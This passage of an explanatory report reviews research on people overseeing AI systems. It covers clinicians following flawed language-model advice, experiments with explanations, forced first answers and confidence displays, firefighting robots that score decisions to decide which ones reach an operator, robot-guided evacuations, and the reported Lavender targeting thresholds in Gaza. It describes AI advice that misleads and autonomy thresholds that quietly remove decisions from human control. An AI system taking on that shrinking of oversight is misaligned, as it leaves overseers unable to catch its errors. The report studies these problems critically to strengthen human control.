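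Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent, and those whose advice included errors scored 73.3 percent. The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If it did as well as the first group on those, it must have scored more than 20 points lower than the first group on the three flawed cases. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent did. The course evidently did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

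A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had more success with a warning signal. It gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of other families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice.

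A rating from other models is closer to an independent check than more reasoning from the model that gave the advice. But the researchers had inserted these errors by hand, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make them too. When the mistakes are their own, models trained on much of the same text may make some of the same ones, and the light could then be green when the advice is wrong.

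Physicians and AI can also make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant followed every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in a random subset. They included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations where they saw the suggestions, compared with 62.3 percent where they did not.

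When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8 percent of those where it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion can explain only the 17-point difference, and even that might be due to chance. Without this comparison, all of the 55.8 percent would have looked like automation bias. Similarly, some of the radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnoses would probably have made the same mistake alone.

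The doctors in the Spanish study could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in real practice. The company that makes the assistant is also among the study's listed affiliations.

### Checking a source in a working clinic

Trials with real patients are more reassuring, although they measure different things. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a large trial in which a generative AI tool was safe and improved clinicians' decisions, but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

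Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying from AI. In their trial at two hospitals in western China, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes without it.

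The researchers tested whether a statistical classifier could distinguish notes by specialists who had received a report from notes by those who had not. It did little better than chance. Tao and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that specialists did not adopt the AI's output directly. The result does make wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show how often specialists resisted wrong suggestions. A specialist could accept a wrong diagnosis and write it up in her own words, and a few such cases would hardly change the notes as a whole. Specialists evidently used the suggestions. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

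They spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. That is enough time to read a suggestion, but checking a cited source takes several steps. A doctor has to open the source, find the passage, and decide whether it states what the AI claims or merely discusses the same disease or drug. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians could not reliably tell these apart. The doctor also has to check whether the passage is up to date and applies to her patient, and consider what the AI did not cite, since another guideline may recommend something else.

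The physicians who used CORA had much of this work done for them, because the passages were already open and the relevant sentences were highlighted. The researchers expected each question to take one to two minutes, and no patient was waiting. Even so, the physicians often accepted a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when a search has found little and that distinguish sources that prove the answer from those that are only on the same subject.

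A cited guideline is also only partly an independent check, because people wrote it without the AI but the AI chose the passage. Even a genuine, current guideline on blood thinners would not have shown the doctor in the first section that her patient's kidneys were failing.

Claims about the patient are often quicker to check than claims about medicine. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that a patient had a fever, but one physician noticed that the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C). The physician could catch this error from the case notes without consulting a guideline.

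## Experiments on helping people catch an AI's errors

The physician who noticed that 99.6 °F was not a fever needed only a glance at the case notes. Researchers have tried to make other errors as easy to catch by changing what an AI displays and when people see it. Most participants were students or members of the public doing tasks in which a wrong answer harmed nobody: solving mazes, judging used-car prices or answering logic questions.

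The percentages from these experiments don't apply to hospital wards or military command posts. Doctors and soldiers know their work far better than the volunteers know used cars, and they have more reason to care about the result. The AI was also wrong in a fifth to a half of the cases, which no hospital would accept. Most sessions lasted half an hour or less, too short to show whether people eventually stop paying attention to a delay or a warning. The comparisons between designs are more likely to apply where the differences depend on time and effort, because busy doctors have little of either to spare.

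### Checking has to cost less than redoing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For example, if an AI reports that there is a way through a maze but gives no explanation, a person can check only by solving the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, since a bad path doesn't prove that no good one exists.

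A quoted passage can work in the same way. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that an AI wrongly labels as positive. The AI highlights real praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to discover the error, so the AI hasn't saved her any work. Lists of feature weights are no better. A list may show that age raised someone's predicted risk of reoffending, but nobody can tell from the weights whether he will reoffend.

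On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than whether the person can check the answer. Even a poor AI could then be useful. Suppose it is right in 10 percent of cases and the person alone would be right in 80 percent. If she can always tell when it is right, she takes its answer in those cases and solves the rest herself:

**0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82**

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people check the AI's answer. People working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone in only three of those 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five of the 29 results, the explanation did let people check the answer, and people working with the AI outperformed both every time. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results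 were published, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats following an AI without checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Across five experiments, 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits, advised by a simulated AI that was normally right 80 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path it suggested went through a wall.

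In small and medium mazes, seeing the path did not detectably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were no better than no explanation, presumably because they were tedious to follow. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

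These experiments support the hypothesis, but under very favourable conditions, because the simulated AI always showed exactly where it had gone wrong. Software that has missed a kidney result can't highlight that mistake, but it could show the date of the result it used and link to the patient's latest results. For the doctor with two minutes, that would probably be more useful than a longer list of reasons.

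### Logic questions and used cars

Experiments published in 2026 disagree about whether explanations written by language models help people catch errors. The most encouraging result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each student answered the same ten questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. Groups of 20 saw its answer alone or with one addition:

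| What the students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were more accurate than the model, which scored 60 percent. In every 100 answers, they corrected 19 of its 40 errors and rejected between six and seven of its 60 right answers. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than that of students who saw only the model's answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting right answers more often, and about 8 came from correcting wrong answers more often.

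The gain in accuracy was statistically significant. The evidence on corrected errors is weaker, partly because Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for accuracy and for corrections, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. They also had no group that answered the logic questions without AI, so the 47.5 percent does not measure resistance to wrong advice, which counts only people who would have answered correctly without AI.

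Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with visual puzzles, in which students had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Students who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2 percent of its errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI, although the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Students who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer.

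Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict from a short table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied predictions with either no explanation or a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, but accuracy did not improve. A further analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Reliance rose most clearly with neutral explanations, and the extremely persuasive ones may have put people off. They also slowed people down, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen.

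The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had a similar result. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People rejected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants also saw one verdict based on the car's photographs and another based on its specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the AI more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right. People did not become more careful when the verdicts conflicted.

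The checking-cost hypothesis explains much of this. The answer to a logic question follows from the text on the page, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against that text. Whether a student passed depends on things that aren't in the table, and a fair price depends on a market the participant can't see, so no explanation could have let people verify those answers. The visual puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, but a reader has to translate a written explanation back into shapes, as with the written directions for the maze.

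Nobody has tested this explanation across these tasks, and the experiments used different models and participants. Cohen and colleagues paid for every correct answer, whereas participants in the other two studies received a fixed sum. Payment can't be the whole reason, though, because the visual puzzles had the same reward. Fok and Weld had classed written reasons for logic questions as not letting people check the answer. If experts can misjudge this for a test question, a hospital shouldn't assume that doctors can check an explanation because it looks checkable. It should give them some wrong advice in a simulation and count how much they catch.

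Placing the evidence beside the advice is another way to make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two source documents were one click away, and 64 percent of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies where the sources were external links, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on them.

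Of the people who had an explanation, 55 to 57 percent opened every document, compared with 83 percent of those without one. People used wrong verdicts 36 percent of the time overall, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to this rate. So the reduced checking did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it would matter more if the explanation left out something in the documents.

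### Answering first or waiting for the advice

Designers can also leave the explanation unchanged and make people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. This is called *cognitive forcing*. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

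Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In one version, participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the advice appeared only if they clicked a button. The researchers analysed the three versions as a group, and found no significant differences among them:

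| What participants saw | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Advice with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient more than three times as often with forcing as without it. They accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent without forcing, though some of those who rejected it chose another wrong one. They still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing also made people reject more good advice. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, accuracy when it was right seems to have fallen from about 72 to 67 percent. Clinicians in the datasets analysed by Campagner and colleagues had also answered first, and they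 too kept their own answers both when they should have and when they shouldn't have.

A hospital might gladly accept this tradeoff when accepting a wrong dose can kill and rejecting a right one only means getting a second opinion. Having the person answer first also leaves a record of what she thought before the AI could influence her.

On average, participants found the forcing designs only modestly less acceptable. They rated them as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64, and gave them lower ratings for trust and preference, though those differences could have been due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the systems they liked and trusted most, so a hospital that chose software by its doctors' preferences could easily pick the wrong version. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit most from forcing.

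Some of these designs can be too slow for urgent decisions. A 30-second wait would take a quarter of the two minutes the doctor has in the first section, and half of the minute the Patriot crew had. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice adds no fixed delay, but they have to make the decision twice whenever the AI disagrees.

### Evidence for and against each option

The maze also shows why a good argument for one option may not be enough. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. A path to the recommended exit proves that there is a route, but not that it is the shortest. They predict that people would do better if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. Choosing a treatment is often similar, since a suitable drug may still be worse than another.

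Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes decision support built around such comparisons, which he calls *evaluative AI*. The software may filter out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to make a recommendation. The user picks a possibility to consider and asks for the evidence for and against it, then does the same for the alternatives and decides for herself. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version for skin cancer that shows users which features of an image count for and against each diagnosis.

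That tool measures each feature by its *weight of evidence*, which compares how often the feature occurs when a diagnosis is true and when it is false:

**weight of evidence = log (probability if true ÷ probability if false)**

If a pattern appeared in 60 percent of melanomas and 20 percent of other spots, the ratio would be 3 and the weight would be positive. A pattern more common in harmless spots would have a negative weight and count against melanoma.

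Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this approach experimentally in *Towards the New XAI*. With it, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also rejected slightly more good advice than people who received recommendations.

The format has to include the evidence against each option. The radiologists who received five possible diagnoses from GPT-4, each with a short justification, often chose a wrong one. A display that gives the evidence for and against still comes from a single system, so it isn't an independent check. If the software has an outdated kidney result, for example, the screen won't show the evidence against a full dose. Comparing several options also takes longer than reading one recommendation, so the design suits a clinic appointment better than a missile warning.

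### Showing uncertainty

People can quickly read a number for how sure the AI is and use it to decide which cases need their limited time. This requires the number to be *calibrated*, meaning that when the AI reports 70 percent confidence, for example, it is right about 70 percent of the time. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiment, in which people made better decisions when a prediction came with information about uncertainty than when it came alone.

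Other results are less favourable. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw a confidence figure whenever the simulated AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation. In the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities for every option corrected 37.5 percent of the AI's errors, the highest rate of any group with AI, but the difference may have been due to chance. Probabilities did not improve accuracy on the logic questions, where the model often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities.

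People respond to these numbers, whether or not they should. Participants in the fact-checking study used the AI's verdict 63 percent of the time when it displayed high certainty and 47 percent when it displayed low certainty. Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the AI was right, which means participants were responding to a useless signal. The Soviet satellite system reported its highest level of confidence in missiles that did not exist.

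Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have scored on the visual puzzles. The rule accepts the AI's answer when the AI gives its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. It would have scored 69.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for the students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it needs to be tested on new data. The rule would also take final authority away from the person whenever the AI is confident, including when it is wrong.

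### Testing the system instead of explaining it

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue against trying to explain complex models to the people who use them. They argue that an accurate account of a large neural network is too complicated for a doctor to follow, while a simple one leaves out or misstates what the network does and gives her a false sense of understanding. They propose instead that experts in each field test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical testing showed that it was effective.

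Much of the evidence favours better testing. Experts with time to examine a system can find problems that a doctor in the middle of a case would miss, as the pneumonia team did. The argument against explanations is weaker. Afroogh and colleagues cite the drop in accuracy among clinicians who saw biased advice with heat maps, but clinicians who saw biased advice without heat maps did no better. A path drawn through a maze is simple, yet it can expose a mistake without describing how the AI found the path.

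Even with certification, doctors also have to judge each patient's case. Clinical trials established that acetaminophen is safe at normal doses for most people, but a doctor who prescribes it still has to find out whether the patient's liver is failing.

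## Firefighting robots that leave moral decisions to people

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have studied an arrangement in which a robot searching a burning building chooses who makes each decision. It makes some itself and passes those with the most moral weight to a person.

The experiments are simulations modelled on a real robot. The Rotterdam Fire Brigade sends it into buildings too dangerous for firefighters, and an operator steers it remotely. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) explain that people in rescue robotics want such robots to do more by themselves, to reduce the operator's workload. Verhagen and colleagues propose that the robot identify morally sensitive decisions and leave them to the operator, who can also take over any other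 decision.

### Scoring a decision

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) describe two firefighting robots they built to leave morally sensitive decisions to a person. Firefighters first named the facts that matter in four kinds of decision. Then 54 people rated how morally sensitive various situations were, from 0 to 6, and the researchers used the ratings to fit a formula for each kind of decision. If the formula predicts a rating above a threshold, the robot passes the decision to the person. Otherwise the robot decides, following firefighting guidelines as far as possible.

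One of the four decisions is whether to send in firefighters to help find the source of the fire. They might find it sooner than the robot, but the heat or a collapse could kill them. The formula is:

**sensitivity = 3.58 + victims − 0.020 × minutes until collapse − temperature**

The victims term is 0 if nobody is inside, 2.27 if that is unclear, 3.76 for one person and 3.26 for several. The temperature term is 0 if the heat is close to the safety limit, 0.61 if it is above the limit and 1.48 if it is below. Suppose the building will stand for another 90 minutes, the heat is close to the limit, and the robot does not know whether anyone is inside:

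**3.58 + 2.27 − 0.020 × 90 − 0 = 4.05**

The less autonomous robot has a threshold of 3.5, so it would pass this decision to the person. The more autonomous robot has a threshold of 5.0 and would keep it. Other information about the victims would change the result:

| What the robot has recorded | Score | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person inside | 5.54 | Person decides | Person decides |
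| Several people inside | 5.04 | Person decides | Person decides |
| Unclear | 4.05 | Person decides | Robot decides |
| Nobody inside | 1.78 | Robot decides | Robot decides |

So the robot is more likely to make the decision itself when its data don't show whether anyone is inside than when they show that someone is. If it has wrongly recorded the building as empty, neither version will hand the decision to a person. Faulty information could therefore lead to a bad decision and also make it less likely that a person will decide.

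Heat has a similar effect. When the temperature rises above the safety limit, the score for a situation with an unclear number of victims falls from 4.05 to 3.44, and both robots make the decision themselves. Raters may have seen less of a dilemma once the building was too hot to enter, though holding the firefighters back could still mean leaving someone inside.

### Two robots and three explanations

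Verhagen and colleagues tested the robots with 72 people, mostly young and well educated, recruited from their university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised one robot and then the other, for up to 15 minutes each, as it searched a simulated building of 14 offices. The more autonomous robot passed 19 percent of decisions to the person, and the less autonomous one passed 71 percent.

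For each decision, a message described the situation and the options, gave the sensitivity score and stated who would decide. Pandeva (2024) gives the wording in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, a bachelor's thesis that used a version of the same simulation. When the robot kept a decision, its message said "I will make this decision" and reminded the person that they could take it over.

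A third of the explanations stopped there. Another version added a chart of *feature contributions*, showing how much each fact had raised or lowered the score. Because the score is a simple sum, the chart accurately explained why the robot had kept the decision or passed it on. The last version instead listed possible good and bad consequences of both options. The researchers had written these lists by hand before the experiment, so they contained no information about the robot's calculations. They resemble the evidence for and against each option that Miller proposes giving people instead of a recommendation.

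Each participant saw only one kind of explanation but worked with both robots, which allowed the researchers to separate the two effects:

| Measure | More autonomous robot, compared with the less autonomous one | Consequences, compared with the other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's competence | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Moral trust (seeing it as ethical and sincere) | Lower | No clear difference |
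| Stated agreement with who decided | Lower | No clear difference |
| How often people left the robot's choice of decider unchanged | Less often | Less often |
| Meaningful human control score | Lower | No clear difference |

Autonomy therefore affected both what people thought of the robot and what they did. The differences in opinion were modest, with average moral trust at 5.44 out of 7 for the more autonomous robot and 5.81 for the less autonomous one.

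Explanations affected only what people did. People who saw consequences took more decisions away from the robot than those who saw feature contributions or nothing extra. With the more autonomous robot, they did so increasingly often as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such trend. This suggests that seeing consequences helped people pick out the decisions that mattered, rather than merely making them interfere more. But the evidence for this pattern is limited. It comes from a further analysis in which each point on the chart is based on 25 decisions on average, and the overall link between explanations and behaviour was weak.

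It makes sense that describing the consequences had more effect than an accurate chart of the score. Someone who reads that firefighters may die, or that a victim may stay undiscovered, can see at once why she might want to decide for herself, but if she learns only that the fire's unknown location added 0.39 to a score, she still has to work out why that matters. One participant who saw no additional information did not understand how the robot had calculated sensitivity and judged each situation without it.

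Two student projects also found little benefit in giving people further explanations. Pandeva gave 20 people general statements about when the robot passes decisions to a person, and compared them with 20 who had only the ordinary explanations. She found no significant difference in trust, satisfaction or how often people overruled the robot. In *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, Negrila reports that visual explanations did not significantly change the quality of the interaction either, and suggests that they may have overloaded people with information. Pandeva's groups were small, and in both projects people already trusted the robot and were satisfied with its ordinary explanations, which left little room for improvement.

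### Whether people had more control

The control score combined five measures: how much control people felt they had, how well they followed events, how well they understood the robot, whether they intervened at the right times, and how responsible they felt. A person's score was the lowest of the five, on the view that control is only as good as its weakest part. The average score was 47 out of 100 with the more autonomous robot and 51 with the less autonomous one.

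Part of that small gap comes from how the researchers counted interventions. A person working with the more autonomous robot lost marks for failing to take over a sensitive decision. Nobody could make this mistake with the less autonomous robot, because it had already passed every decision above 3.5 to the person.

The less autonomous robot passed more decisions to people, but their feeling of being in control, which included time pressure and keeping an overview, was the weakest measure twice as often as with the more autonomous robot. It was also the weakest measure more often for people who saw consequences, which may be why their extra interventions did not raise their scores.

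Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people would rather be more involved than have a more autonomous robot. The results for moral trust and agreement support this, but the answers to the direct question about preference support it less strongly. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the robots, and 22 of those 38 preferred the less autonomous one.

The experiment also can't show whether people made better decisions than the robot. Most participants rescued every victim, and neither autonomy nor explanations affected how many they saved. A simulation in which some of the robot's decisions led to deaths would be a better test of whether consequences help people catch errors.

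### The decisions that never reach the person

The person had the same formal power over both robots, since she could take over any decision at any time. But the threshold determined which decisions the robot passed to her and which she could only veto. To use her veto, she had to notice in time that she wanted to step in.

The people surveyed became uncomfortable with a robot deciding when sensitivity reached about 4.2, so the researchers thought participants should take over any decision between 4.2 and 5.0 that the more autonomous robot kept. On average, participants did so 27 percent of the time. Of 100 such decisions, the less autonomous robot would have given the person all of them, while with the more autonomous robot she would have made about 27. Whoever chose the threshold moved the other 73 from the person to the robot without changing her formal authority.

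In the 2024 paper, a *hit* occurs when the person takes over a sensitive decision that the robot has wrongly kept, and a *miss* occurs when she does not. Five experts on human control gave their views on the idea for the paper. All five thought misses by an overloaded operator indicate a lack of meaningful control, and one described "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility". Most also saw little meaningful control when the operator misses a decision because she does not realise it is sensitive. One expert pointed out that because the operator still has the ability and authority to step in, the robot is then, strictly speaking, under human control, but not necessarily in a meaningful way.

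There is a good argument for letting the robot choose when to ask, because an operator who has to approve every movement may have no attention left for the decision that could kill someone. But she can be sure of catching the robot's misjudgments only if she watches every decision it makes without asking, which is the work the arrangement was meant to spare her. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, an earlier study, compared three ways of dividing moral decisions between people and machines. According to Pandeva, it found that people under stress and a heavy workload seldom read the explanations.

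How the person could notice that she never received a decision depends on what went wrong. In the simplest case, the robot has the facts right but its threshold for passing decisions on is too high. The simulated robots announced each decision they kept, so the person could read the message and object. A running count of decisions kept and passed on would also help, since almost half the participants missed the difference between 19 and 71 percent.

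A low score caused by wrong facts is harder to spot. If the robot has wrongly recorded that a building is empty, its message will look routine, and a chart of feature contributions will accurately show that the absence of victims lowered the score. The person needs independent information, such as a neighbour's report of someone at a window or a list of who was at work that day. A fire service could also require the robot to hand certain decisions to a person whatever their score, including any that might send firefighters inside or keep them out.

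The hardest choices to notice are those that the robot doesn't treat as decisions. Both robots always went to the closest unexplored office. The order of the search could determine who is still alive when the robot arrives, even though it looks like a matter of navigation. The formulas covered four other kinds of decision, so the search order never received a score. The operator could see where the robot was going, but no message would prompt her to ask whether it should go elsewhere first. People who later review a full record of the robot's movements might find such choices and add them to the list for the next fire.

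### Choosing from three destinations

A robot can also leave every choice to a person but limit her options. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) describes a small physical robot called TEAMS that searches a mock building made of cardboard boxes. The firefighters he consulted wanted help with navigation but preferred explicit human control to a fully autonomous robot. TEAMS therefore proposes three destinations, shows the reasons for its ranking, and drives to the one the person picks.

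Four people tried TEAMS and also steered the robot with a joystick. They preferred TEAMS and crashed less with it, but typically found a third of the victims, compared with three-quarters when steering. Four people are too few to establish which method is better. One participant objected that the robot chose the targets and allowed only small steps.

A firefighting expert who watched recordings thought TEAMS was better than steering by camera through smoke, but he wanted operators to be able to take full manual control when none of the three destinations was right. He also pointed out that a crew might sometimes map the whole building before helping victims. The robot's rules made places near a victim more attractive, so they contained an answer to that moral question before the operator saw her three options.

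### Following a robot that had just failed

A person may also follow a robot's guidance despite being free to reject it and having good reason to do so. In a study by Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), a robot first guided each of 26 participants in an ordinary, non-emergency task. It navigated badly for half of them. Minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and filled the area with artificial smoke, and all 26 participants followed the robot's guidance to find the way out.

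Participants who had seen the robot fail had better evidence against it than most clinicians in the earlier experiments had against their software. They could also reject its guidance by walking another way, without having to interpret a heat map or find an override button. But the result may partly reflect trust in the researchers, since people in a university experiment can reasonably assume that nobody will lead them into danger. The experiment also involved only one robot and 26 people, a decade ago, so it is poor evidence of how often people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire.

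Later work by researchers from the same group complicates these results. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) repeats the finding that people tend to follow a robot despite its earlier mistakes, but acknowledges that many factors remain unexplored. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in the group's earlier simulations, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues ran another physical evacuation, with 14 people, but they aimed to predict how people move behind a robot, not to test an unreliable one again.

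In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot away from the crowd when it explained its directions. An explanation could therefore save lives if the crowd is heading for a blocked exit, but if the robot is wrong, it could draw people away from a crowd that is going the right way.

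## The Lavender target lists in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say the army used a score and a threshold to choose which people to bomb in Gaza, much as the firefighting robots did to choose which decisions to pass to a person. The war began after militants led by Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. The officers say that a program called Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how closely they resembled known militants, and that officers then approved the names with high ratings.

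The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six officers. All six had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. The magazine identifies them only by a letter or not at all. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm what the officers said. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the central claims.

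### How likeness becomes a score

According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, and believes the tool he described was either Lavender or one built on the same technology, a method called *positive-unlabeled learning*.

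Lavender starts with a list of people the army already considers militants. It also has data on everyone else, such as phone records, contacts and movements, but nobody has labeled these people as militants or civilians. The program finds features that are more common among the listed people than in the general population, then rates each resident by how closely their data match that pattern. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the result a statistical "likeness" to the known cases.

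The features Lavender used are not public. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples for a similar machine, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Civilians do these things too, especially in a war. On 13 October, the army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours, so a change of address would soon have been very weak evidence that someone was a militant.

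Because the rating measured likeness, a rating of 80 did not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance that a man was a militant. The rating also depended on who was in the training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained partly on rescue workers will tend to pick out other people who communicate like them.

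### Lowering the threshold

Ratings become a list of targets only when someone chooses a threshold. These invented numbers show what can happen as it falls:

| Threshold | Names on the list | Wrong names | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 7,000 | 23% |

Someone who sampled the list at a threshold of 80 would correctly report 90 percent accuracy. If a commander then lowered the threshold to 70, the list would gain 10,000 names, half of them wrong. An officer who still relied on the 90 percent figure would trust the new names far too much.

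The officers said the army changed Lavender's threshold. B., a senior officer, recalled that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that people shouted at his team to bring more targets. He said the list of people Lavender marked reached 37,000 names at its peak, but the officers did not say how many of them the army attacked. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began listing police officers and civil defence staff.

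### A 10 percent error rate and a 20-second check

The officers said that Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas for 90 percent of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons for a rating or the raw intelligence behind it.

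The sample was large enough for a rough estimate of accuracy. With 300 names, for example, the true accuracy would probably lie between 87 and 93 percent. A bigger uncertainty is what the staff counted as a link to Hamas. If they accepted police officers, they would have counted Lavender as correct about men who, as B. put it, "don't really endanger soldiers".

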